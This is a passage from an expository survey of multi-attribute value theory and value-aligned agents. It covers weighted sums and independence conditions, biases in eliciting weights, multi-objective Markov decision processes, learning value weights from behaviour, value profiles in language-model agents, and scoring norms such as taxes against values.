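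A group of values is preferentially independent of the others if a person's preferences between options that differ only within the group do not depend on the levels of the other values. If this is true of every group, the values are mutually preferentially independent. The economist Gerard Debreu gave the standard theorem in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959). If preferences are complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps, and at least three values affect them, mutual preferential independence guarantees that a sum of scores, one for each value, can represent them.

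*Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) points out that it is often reasonable to assume each single value is independent of the rest. Independence for larger groups of values is a much stricter condition. Suppose the driver also cares about comfort, and would accept up to 15 extra minutes to save a litre of fuel in a warm car, but only 5 if the heating is broken. The driver prefers a shorter journey and lower fuel use in both cases, so each of these values is independent of the rest when considered singly. But the exchange rate between time and fuel depends on comfort, so no fixed pair of weights can describe it. The designer could merge time and comfort into a single value, such as minutes of discomfort, or add up functions of overlapping groups of values instead of single ones.

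With only two values, such as health and desire, preferential independence requires only that the order of levels on each value stays the same at every level of the other. This doesn't guarantee that a sum can represent the person's preferences, so the theorem needs another condition, named after Gerhard Thomsen. Let a, b and c be levels of one value and p, q and r levels of the other. If the person finds (a, q) and (b, p) equally good, and finds (b, r) and (c, q) equally good, then they must also find (a, r) and (c, p) equally good. In a sum, this follows from adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides.

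These conditions guarantee only that the totals rank the options correctly. For the gap between two totals to show how much better one option is, the gain from moving between two levels of one value must also be the same whatever the levels of the others. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) call this condition difference independence in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*.

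### The stronger condition under risk

Atkinson and Bench-Capon multiply weighted sums by probabilities. This requires the values to be additively independent, and it is not enough for the sums to correctly rank outcomes that are certain. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) defines additive independence as indifference between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for each value taken separately.

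Suppose an elderly user cares about health and company. One care plan has an even chance of leaving the user healthy with company or ill and alone. A second plan has an even chance of leaving the user healthy and alone or ill with company. Both plans give a 50 per cent chance of health and a 50 per cent chance of company, so any weighted sum rates them equally. But many people would choose the second plan, because company matters most to someone who is ill and this plan rules out being ill and alone.

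Suppose the utility is 1 for health with company, 0.7 for health alone, 0.5 for illness with company and 0 for illness alone. The first plan then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.6. A weighted sum, for example with weights of 0.7 for health and 0.3 for company, could still rank the four outcomes correctly when they are certain, and it fails only when they are uncertain.

The standard treatment of such interactions is by the decision analysts Howard Raiffa and Ralph Keeney, whose *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975) circulated as a manuscript before its publication as a book. Under a weaker condition, called mutual utility independence, a person's preferences between gambles on one value don't depend on the level of the other. The utility function can then include a product of the two values. If h and c are 1 when the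 user has health and company and 0 otherwise, the function for the care plans is:

u = 0.7h + 0.5c − 0.2hc

The negative last term means that each value partly makes up for the lack of the other. Another solution is to treat the interaction as a separate value, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon do with equality between the two players' shares in the Ultimatum Game.

### How analysts ask for weights

To find exchange rates between features, an analyst has to ask about amounts. In swing weighting, the person imagines an option with the worst available level of every feature and chooses which one to raise to its best level first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the person rates the other improvements against it. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, asked car buyers how important a rise in performance from 5 to 8 was compared with a rise in style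 from 4 to 7.

In a trade-off question, a person adjusts one option until it is as good as another. Sun and colleagues used apartments with a monthly rent of €600 to €1,500, a commute of 5 to 15 kilometres, and shops 100 to 500 metres away. Someone who considers rent most important would compare two apartments equally far from the shops, one with the highest rent and the shortest commute, and the other with the longest commute. The person then says at what rent the second apartment would be as good as the first. If the answer is €1,050 and every euro counts the same, the shorter commute is worth half of the full drop in rent from €1,500 to €600, so commuting gets half the weight of rent. If the equivalent answer for the shops is €1,320, distance to the shops gets a fifth of the weight of rent. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights for rent, commute and shops are about 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12.

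The same questions can test whether values should be added. After participants had found two equally good apartments, Sun and colleagues moved the shops closer to both and asked whether the two were still equally good. If they aren't, the exchange rate between rent and commuting depends on how close the shops are.

Both methods involve options that rarely exist. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study about an invasive species, notes that experts may struggle to judge combinations in which every feature but one is at its worst. Its method lets them compare more familiar combinations and give a range of answers, which produces a set of possible weights instead of a single one.

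### Weights that ignore the range

If people understood weights as exchange rates, they would change them when the range covered by a 0-to-100 scale changed. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 20 students weight the features of apartments and of sites for a gas plant, then repeat the task with a different range for one feature. They told the students to take ranges into account. Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct.

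The required changes were often small, so a second experiment used a simpler case. Students learned that the experimenter gave a car's gas mileage twice as much weight as its heaviness, for mileages between 10 and 30 miles per gallon. All the mileages then doubled. Since the top and bottom of the scale were now twice as far apart, the ratio of the weights should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 said the weights should stay the same, and five gave the right answer.

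Another group learned that the weights had to change, and two thirds of the 21 usable answers went in the wrong direction according to the experimenter's scores, which treated every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable. But a student thinking about fuel had a reason to lower the weight, because going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves twice as much fuel per mile as going from 20 to 60.

Later studies mostly agree that people adjust their weights too little. Researchers measure the adjustment with an index that is 0 if the weights don't change and 1 if they change as much as they should. The index averaged 0.34 in experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber, published in 1993 as *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Methods that mention amounts lead to much more adjustment than direct ratings of importance, though still too little. Monat cites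 a 1995 study by Gregory Fischer in which the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

These errors often don't affect the decision. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights and the correct weights led to different best options in only 3 of 40 cases. The danger is greatest when the options barely differ on a feature with a high weight. In Monat's example, three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. The price scale runs from the worst available price to the best, so the cheapest car gets the full 10 points for price. It wins easily, although it has the worst mileage and style and no advantage in performance. With weights adjusted to an index of 0.62, it still wins, but only by 5.07 to 4.94.

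Monat keeps the importance ratings and fixes the ends of each scale by asking buyers what price they would consider excellent and what price terrible. If these are $12,000 and $20,000, the three prices score between 4.875 and 5.125, and the better car ranks first. In an experiment with 42 people and similar cars, 6 people's swing weights ranked the cheapest car above a slightly better one that cost $100 more, while nobody's weights did so with the fixed scales. Monat treats this as an improvement, but a buyer might reasonably prefer to save the $100.

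The fixed scales also leave the exchange rate implicit. Participants' excellent prices ranged from $10,000 to $22,000 and their terrible prices from $22,000 to $60,000. If two people give price the same weight, but one has a scale from $10,000 to $60,000 and the other has a scale from $18,000 to $31,000, the first counts each dollar about a quarter as much as the second. Unless they meant to disagree about the value of a dollar, at least one of them has the wrong weight.

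### Weights that depend on the question

People's weights also depend on where the questioning starts. One common method, SMART, gives the least important feature 10 points and works up, while swing weighting gives the most important feature 100 and works down. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, had students use both methods to choose a mode of transport. SMART produced higher weights than swing weighting for the most important features and lower weights for the least important. A default setting can also affect weights. In *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017), voters set weights for parts of a budget with sliders that started at 5, and they rarely moved one down.

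Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in trade-off questions, which had performed best in Fischer's study. Each of their 336 participants answered one set of questions that used the most important feature as the yardstick and another that used the least important.

| Average weight | Most important feature as yardstick | Least important feature as yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
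| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. In each question, participants improved the more important of two features from its worst level until the improvement was worth as much as a full improvement in the other. They probably stopped too soon, which gives the adjusted feature too much weight. The adjusted feature is always the most important one in the first set of questions, but is sometimes the middle one in the second. The two sets produce similar average weights that nevertheless imply quite different prices. For someone who ranks rent first and commuting second, and who values each euro the same as any other euro and each kilometre the same as any other kilometre, commuting one kilometre less is worth about €41 a month with the first set of weights and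 €54 with the second. One participant's weight for the middle feature differed by 0.66 between the two sets.

Sun and colleagues recommend fitting one set of weights to both sets of answers. The resulting averages for the two most important features lie between the original averages. One would expect this from a compromise, and it doesn't show that the new weights are more accurate. Rezaei and colleagues point out that in almost all real decisions, nobody knows the true weights.

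## Weighted values over sequences of actions, and learning the weights

A care robot that orders dinner every evening has to evaluate sequences of actions as well as single choices, because what it orders on Monday affects what is in the fridge on Tuesday. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which researchers have adapted to handle several values at once.

### One reward for each value

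A Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy determines what the agent does in each state. A deterministic policy picks one action, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Designers often reduce later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a good policy by trying actions and receiving rewards.

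The model has only one agent, so the behaviour of other people who affect the outcome becomes part of the probabilities in T. An AATS+V shows what happens if the other train moves, while a Markov decision process also needs the probability that it will.

In the version with several values, which researchers call multi-objective, the reward is a list with one number per value:

R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), R₂(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a))

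These numbers are extents. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this model for agents whose values guide their behaviour. The grounding of a value is then a reward function, such as minus the fuel that a car burns on each stretch of road. For a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions), they assume that the extent for a value is the sum over the steps:

Aᵢ(τ) = Σₜ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)

This works well for fuel and time, but less well for fairness in the sense of an equal workload, because whether a task is fair depends on how much work everyone has done.

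An agent's value system is its overall ordering of the trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent it by a weighted sum of the extents, with no negative weights. Two different sets of weights therefore represent the same value system if they put all the trajectories in the same order.

### Why a weighted sum can be scored step by step

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the agent adds up each value over the whole trajectory and then applies the weights, or applies the weights at every step and then adds up the results:

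Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)

The right-hand side is an ordinary sum of single rewards, so a designer can replace the list of rewards at each step with one number and use any standard method for Markov decision processes. The best action then depends only on the current state.

Other ways of combining values lose this property. Suppose a robot is designed to maximize the lower of the user's two totals, health and enjoyment. One day adds 3 to health and nothing to enjoyment, and the next day does the reverse. Taking the lower score each day and adding the results gives 0, but taking the lower of the two totals at the end gives 3.

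The robot also has to remember what it has already done. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), an agent with this rule can add either 4 to both values or 5 to the second value only. If its totals so far are 3 and 3, it should add 4 to both, which gives 7 and 7 rather than 3 and 8. If its totals are 5 and 0, it should add 5 to the second, which gives 5 and 5 rather than 9 and 4. The designer can include the running totals in each state, but this multiplies the number of states, as recording the farmer's past would have done.

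*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three points at which an agent could combine its values: at each step, at the end of each run, or after averaging over many runs. All three give the same best policy when the values are combined by a weighted sum, but they can give different ones under other rules. A single problem may require combining values at more than one of these points.

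Their example is a company with three workers who handle toxic substances, where each worker's exposure is a separate objective. The three daily tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. The workers' skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and a worker with skill k absorbs a fraction 1 − k of the toxicity, plus or minus some random variation. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, that worker absorbs only 17.5 a day but 525 over 30 days. Anyone else who does the task absorbs 28 or 56 that day. Leaving aside the random variation, every schedule crosses one of the thresholds, so the employer has to weigh a harmful daily dose for one person against a harmful monthly dose for another. A weighted sum of the doses doesn't account for either threshold. With equal weights, it minimises total exposure by giving the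 most skilled worker the most toxic task every day.

According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine objectives in these models. The step-by-step calculation is a good practical reason to use them, but not evidence that people's values combine this way.

### The balanced option that no weights select

An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better on one value without being worse on another. A sensible agent can ignore options that are not Pareto-optimal. If every weight is above zero, the option with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, because an alternative that did better on one value and no worse on the rest would have a higher sum. However, a Pareto-optimal option does not always have the highest weighted sum.

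Three care plans might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on health and company. All three are Pareto-optimal. If health has weight w and company has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the first two plans always scores higher than the third. If a user prefers the third plan, perhaps because each of the others leaves one need completely unmet, no weights can represent that preference, and asking more careful questions about exchange rates would not help.

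On a graph with health on one axis and company on the other, the balanced plan lies below the straight line between the extremes. Weighted sums can select only options on the outer edge of the plotted options, called the convex hull. If the balanced plan scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

The balanced plan can also win if the extents are curved. If the extent is the square root of the score, the balanced plan gets about 0.63 on each value and wins whenever w is between 0.37 and 0.63. This adds no difficulty for a single choice. But if the scores are totals over a long sequence, the agent has to add up the whole sequence before taking the square root, so it can no longer score each step separately.

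The case also changes if the robot can randomise. Tossing a coin between the extreme plans gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced plan on both values. If only averages matter, the balanced plan is no longer Pareto-optimal, so nothing is lost when no weights select it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, report that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if the agent may randomise, but not if it has to use a deterministic policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any rule that always favours an improvement in one value when the others stay the same, some mixture of deterministic Pareto-optimal policies is best, and the mixture needs no more policies than there are values.

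Qiu and colleagues add that weights give poor control over the agent's policy. If the robot chooses the health plan with probability q, its average weighted sum is qw + (1 − q)(1 − w). The best q is 1 when w is above 0.5 and 0 when w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every q is equally good. So a designer who wants the robot to choose the health plan 70 per cent of the time can't get that by setting w to 0.7.

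They recommend the Chebyshev rule (which they spell Tchebycheff). The agent measures how far each value falls short of its best achievable level, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and makes the largest result as small as possible. In the coin-tossing example, the average shortfalls are 1 − q for health and q for company. With weights of w and 1 − w, the larger weighted shortfall is smallest when w(1 − q) = (1 − w)q, which simplifies to q = w. A weight of 0.7 on health now produces the health plan 70 per cent of the time. If the robot can't randomise, equal weights select the balanced plan, because its weighted shortfalls are both 0.3, while the larger one for each extreme plan is 0.5.

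Whether a good average is enough depends on the decision. The coin toss gives the user either health or company, never some of each. Roijers and colleagues think it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the example of a daily journey, where a traveller may want to balance cost and comfort over many trips or within each one.

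When a decision is repeated, an agent can often alternate between actions instead of tossing a coin. In another of Roijers and colleagues' examples, three actions are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Over ten days without discounting, always taking the third action yields (10, 10), while alternating between the first two yields (15, 15). With discounting, alternating is still better on both values if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A robot could alternate between pizza and salad in this way, but the method doesn't help with a one-time choice, such as which operation a patient should have.

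### Choosing a weight that makes the ethical policy optimal

A weight can also be an incentive rather than a description of what somebody cares about. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar consider agents that learn from rewards and must put ethics before their own task. For example, a robot that goes to buy something should never steal it.

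Their agent has three reward functions. R₀ rewards progress on its own task, R_N penalises breaking norms, and R_E rewards praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible totals on both R_N and R_E. It is ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy does better on R₀. The designer combines the three into a single reward, R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), and looks for a weight w for which the ethical-optimal policy earns the most combined reward.

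They illustrate this with the Public Civility Game, in which garbage blocks an agent's way to its destination. The agent receives 20 for being at the destination and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. It also loses 10 for violating a norm if it throws the garbage at another agent, and gains 10 for praiseworthy conduct if it pushes the garbage into a bin. The table gives the expected totals from the start of the game, where the reward for using the bin is only 2.4, presumably because of discounting.

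| Policy | Own task | Norms | Praiseworthy conduct | Best for the agent if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Obey the norm but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Push the garbage into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The limits come from setting the weighted sums equal. Throwing the garbage ties with merely obeying the norm when 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, so w = 0.24. Merely obeying the norm ties with using the bin when 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w, so w = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 0.71, and an agent with a standard learning algorithm learned to use the bin.

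They prove that such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy exists. A model with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical policy earns less ethical reward than the ethical policies by a fixed amount, so a large enough w makes its weighted total lower than theirs, however much more it earns on the task. The largest of the weights needed to rule out each unethical policy rules out all of them. Their algorithm finds a suitable weight by comparing only the policies that are best for some w.

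The weight has the same effect as a strict ranking that puts ethics above the agent's own task. This works because the model is finite, which limits how much the agent can gain by misbehaving. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) applies the result to a single reward for obeying norms, and Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez have extended it to several agents that learn together.

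The assumption that an ethical policy exists is strong, because it requires one policy to be best on both norms and praiseworthy conduct. If the agent could reach the bin only by hitting somebody with the garbage, no policy would meet the definition and the theorem would not apply. Yet such conflicts are a main reason for putting values into a model. The guarantee also covers only agents that have learned an optimal policy, and its value depends on the quality of the ethical rewards that the designer wrote.

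Like any weight, w also depends on the units. If the task rewards were ten times larger, the limits would be 2.4 and 7, and an agent with w = 0.71 would go back to throwing garbage. Any change to the task therefore requires a new calculation.

### Learning what each value means

A designer can try to learn the groundings and weights from people instead of writing them by hand. The 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learns the grounding of each value and then each agent's weights. It requires an existing list of values and assumes that everyone shares the same groundings and only the weights differ. This assumption makes different people's weights comparable, but it rules out cases like uHelp, where two groups meant different things by fairness.

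For the groundings, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time. For each pair, the expert gives a number y between 0 and 1 that shows how much better τ is than τ′:

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers normally use for the probability that somebody prefers one option to another. Here it measures the size of the difference between two trajectories instead. The value of y is 0.5 if the trajectories are equally good, 0.73 if τ is better by one unit, and 0.88 if τ is better by two. Given y, the difference is ln(y / (1 − y)).

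A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, then learns the reward function. It starts with arbitrary rewards and uses them to predict y for each pair, and training adjusts its numbers to reduce the errors. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network can represent the true rewards, training reaches the best possible fit, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, then the network's totals for those trajectories differ from the true ones only by a constant. Such a constant doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the trajectories, so the learned grounding is as good as the original for comparing them. If the reward is a weighted sum of p observable features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to learn it exactly.

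Judgements of better or worse would give only the order of the trajectories, which is not enough for a weighted sum. But few experts could say whether a firefighter's conduct was better by 0.73 or by 0.88. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating y from the ratings. The weights then depend on how widely people spread their ratings, which is the same problem with ranges that affected the apartment hunters and car buyers. The number y also cannot represent a hard choice, where neither trajectory is better and they are not equally good.

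### Learning the weights from behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and calculates a policy that makes better actions, as judged by those weights, more probable. It then calculates how often this policy would take each action in each state and compares this with the agent's behaviour. If the policy produces more of a value than the agent did, the algorithm lowers that value's weight, and if it produces less, the algorithm raises it. It repeats these steps until the policy matches the agent's behaviour as closely as possible.

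Learning weights from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. An agent that always chooses a over b and c shows that it ranks a first, but not whether it prefers b or c. A choice between two options only narrows the weights to a range. When the driver with two routes takes the highway, an observer learns only that the weight of efficiency is less than about 2.7 times that of sustainability. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because no action is then better than another.

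Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents whose true groundings and weights they knew. In the Firefighters experiment, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. Its actions include evacuating people, containing the fire, attacking it aggressively, preparing equipment and gathering information. The model has 1,200 states, which describe conditions such as the intensity of the fire, the number of occupants and the firefighter's health. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. Evacuating people from an intense fire without knowing the condition of the building is good for proximity but bad for professionalism.

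The network learned each grounding from 10,000 comparisons of trajectories up to 50 steps long. The learned groundings ranked about 99 per cent of 1,000 new pairs of trajectories the same way as the true groundings, for every set of weights tested. The algorithm then estimated the weights of six simulated firefighters, from one who cared only about proximity to one who cared only about professionalism. Every estimate was within 0.002 of the true weight. For example, it estimated true weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601.

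This accuracy is striking because the weights made only a moderate difference to the results. A firefighter who gave professionalism no weight still averaged 4.25 on it, compared with 4.91 for one who gave weight to nothing else.

The Roadworld experiment used 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. The three values were sustainability (less fuel), comfort (which was lower on faster roads) and efficiency (less time). The groundings were easy to learn because fuel, comfort and time were the network's inputs, and the learned groundings agreed with the true ones in every test. The algorithm also reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers exactly, apart from ties, but it often got their weights wrong.

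| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Correct predictions for new pairs of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between values. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time chooses much the same routes as one who cares about both. If fuel use on every road were exactly proportional to travel time, no amount of data from that network could separate the two weights, because only their combined effect would influence the route.

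How the simulated agents chose probably matters too. The firefighters chose actions at random, with better actions more likely, so any change in their weights changed how often they took each action. The drivers always took the best route, and a small change in their weights usually didn't change which route was best.

The errors hardly matter for predicting routes through the same network, but they would matter if the network changed. The driver in the last row gives fuel no weight and would refuse any delay to save it. According to the learned weights, the driver would accept one extra unit of time to save a little more than three units of fuel. If the city opened a slow road that used very little fuel, the model might wrongly predict that the driver would take it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also count it as an advantage of weights that people can read them as a statement of what a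 driver cares about, but these learned weights would be misleading if read that way.

Both experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. The simulated agents maximised a weighted sum, and the algorithm received the exact frequencies of their actions rather than a limited sample. Real people also act from habit, make mistakes and pursue goals that aren't on the list of values. If someone consistently preferred the balanced care plan, the algorithm would still return weights, but no weights could explain that choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that weights may be too simple, and suggest letting them vary with the situation, for example by giving sustainability more weight in densely populated areas. They have yet to test the method on real sequences of decisions.

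### Language-model agents with value profiles

Many recent agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce and act on language. A designer can give such an agent its priorities in words or numbers, without a reward function. But the agent may not calculate a weighted sum, so researchers have to test whether its choices follow those priorities.

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a small case study in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played an IT professional deciding how to spend the evening after work. The prompt set self-direction at 0.9 and varied hedonism from 0.2 to 0.6. Over 100 trials, the model almost always chose the gym over rest when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and still chose it 93 per cent of the time at 0.6. The paper criticises this as rigid, because even people who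 value self-direction highly often rest after an exhausting day.

That is a fair criticism of a simulated person, but it does not show that the model ignored its weights. If going to the gym serves self-direction as much as resting serves hedonism, a weighted sum favours the gym at all these settings. The prompt gave the model weights but not how far each action serves each value, so there was no correct answer to check its choices against. A better test would also vary how tired the person is and see whether the choice changes at the right point.

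*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) is closer to the models with explicit rewards. Its ValuePlanner agents have numerical weights for seven values, and a language model estimates how much each possible subgoal would add to each value. Agents with different weights behaved in clearly different ways, and gains in hedonism came with losses in stewardship. In one study, people watched an agent without seeing its weights and tried to infer how it ranked the seven values. This is the same task as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' second stage, with human observers in place of the algorithm, and it has the same difficulty. In some plans security and stewardship rose together, so observers would struggle to tell which of the two the agent valued.

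Understanding a value is easier for a model than acting on it. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models either picked the action that best reflected a given value or played a person who held that value and chose an action. They did consistently worse when playing the person, by up to 6.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also found only a weak link between the values models reported on questionnaires and the values they acted on, and the same was true of people.

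This weak link limits what questionnaires can show. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes prompts based on Schwartz's theory and a test of whether a model's values and behaviour are related in the same way as a human's. But the test measures behaviour with a questionnaire too, so a model could pass it and still act differently on real tasks.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) instead puts agents in working software environments where values conflict and ranks the values by what the agents do. Instructions had a large effect on the rankings. In one setup, an agent without special instructions put loyalty first and purity fourth among five moral values, but with a steering prompt, purity came first and loyalty last. Such a prompt may also shift values the designer did not intend to change. A ranking does not show how much of one value the agent would give up for another. The models also had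 different value profiles when acting as agents than when answering multiple-choice questions about the same situations.

A language-model agent also has priorities that its designer did not specify. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) studies agents that use websites through the same screens as people. Agents given an explicit value named it in their reasoning, looked for relevant cues on the page and discussed trade-offs. For example, an agent told to value tradition looked for family-owned businesses. Agents without such instructions favoured low prices, high ratings and bestsellers, which the study interprets as frugality and conformity. A value that the designer leaves out of a weighted sum has a weight of zero, but in a language-model agent it has whatever weight the model acquired in training, and the designer has to measure that weight from the agent's choices.

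## Scoring rules of conduct and combining the weights of several people

A government or an online platform can set norms, such as speed limits or tax rates, for the agents it hosts, but it usually can't choose their values. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) score a norm by how much the world improves or worsens with respect to one value once the norm is in force.

### From a norm to a number

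The designer starts with a transition system and imposes the norm on it, which removes some transitions or changes the states they lead to. For example, without taxes, a worker with savings of x who receives a salary of S ends up with x + S. A 20 per cent tax changes the result to x + 0.8S.

A function pref_v(s, s′) gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much an agent prefers the state s′ to the state s with respect to value v. If P is the set of all paths through the changed system and |p| is the number of steps in path p, the score of norm n is the average change per step:

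align(n, v) = Σ_p Σ_steps pref_v(s, s′) / Σ_p |p|

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, take the average within each path first and then average over the paths:

align(n, v) = (1/|P|) Σ_p (1/|p|) Σ_steps pref_v(s, s′)

The two formulas give the same score if all the paths have the same length. Otherwise, the second gives each step in a short path more influence than each step in a long one. If one path has a single step that improves matters by 0.6 and another has three steps that change nothing, the first formula gives 0.15 and the second gives 0.3.

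To combine preferences across several values or several people, both papers take a plain average. This gives every value a weight of 1, so how much of one value makes up for a loss in another depends on what the designer counts as a change of 1 in each. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that judging values by consequences eventually commits them to the view that values can be measured on a common scale.

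Suppose a town can either tell delivery drivers to always drive slowly or let them drive fast when the road looks clear. The values are safety and efficiency, and each journey has two steps.

| Norm | Path | Change in safety | Change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | Arrive | 0, then 0 | +0.2, then +0.2 |
| Drive fast when clear | Arrive | −0.2, then +0.2 | +0.5, then +0.5 |
| Drive fast when clear | Crash | −0.2, then −0.4 | +0.5, then −0.5 |

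Driving slowly scores 0 for safety and 0.2 for efficiency, an average of 0.1. Driving fast scores −0.15 and 0.25, an average of 0.05, so the town should choose the slow norm.

This result assumes that a crash is as likely as a safe arrival. If only one fast journey in a hundred ends in a crash, the fast norm scores −0.003 for safety and 0.495 for efficiency, and easily ranks higher. To reverse that ranking, the town would have to give safety about 98 times the weight of efficiency. Both papers treat all paths or transitions as equally likely for simplicity and suggest adding probabilities later. Without them, a norm's score does not improve when it makes a bad outcome rarer but still possible.

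The formulas also measure change rather than how good the situation is. In Barez and Torr's driving example, always driving slowly scores 0 for safety because the car stays safe throughout, while driving fast scores about −0.22. A norm that kept a dangerous road exactly as dangerous would also score 0. Adding steps in which nothing changes also improves a bad score. A drop of 0.2 followed by a drop of 0.4 averages −0.3, but if the wrecked car then sits by the road for four more steps, the average is −0.1. Sierra and colleagues' sampling method avoids this distortion when comparing norms because it picks random paths of a fixed length.

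### Taxing the Prisoner's Dilemma

Sierra and colleagues try their formula on a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated ten times. Two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 9 while the other player gets nothing. The three norms are no tax, a tax of one third on all gains, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains.

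They define equality in four ways, from wanting the smallest gap between the players to wanting personal gain regardless of the gap, which is hard to recognise as equality. For a player who wants the smallest gap, measured as a share of the richer player's total, the incremental tax is best whenever one player has a fixed strategy and the other acts at random. For example, if one player always defects and the other cooperates in half of the games, they end up with 60 and 15. A tax of one third leaves them with 40 and 10, so the gap stays at 75 per cent. The incremental tax leaves them with 35 and 15, a gap of 57 per cent.

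However, the incremental tax also reduces the reward for mutual cooperation to 3 each, the same as for mutual defection. Real players would probably notice that they no longer gain anything by cooperating. The simulated players can't respond, because their strategies don't depend on the tax.

### Searching for the best norms

A program can search for good norms instead of comparing a few given ones. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, simulate a society of 200 agents with random initial wealth between 0 and 100. At each step, the model divides the agents by wealth into five groups of 40 and taxes each group's wealth at its own rate. The tax fund grows by 5 per cent and goes back to the agents, with a fixed share for each group. Ten agents always try to evade the tax, and those who are caught pay it plus a fine.

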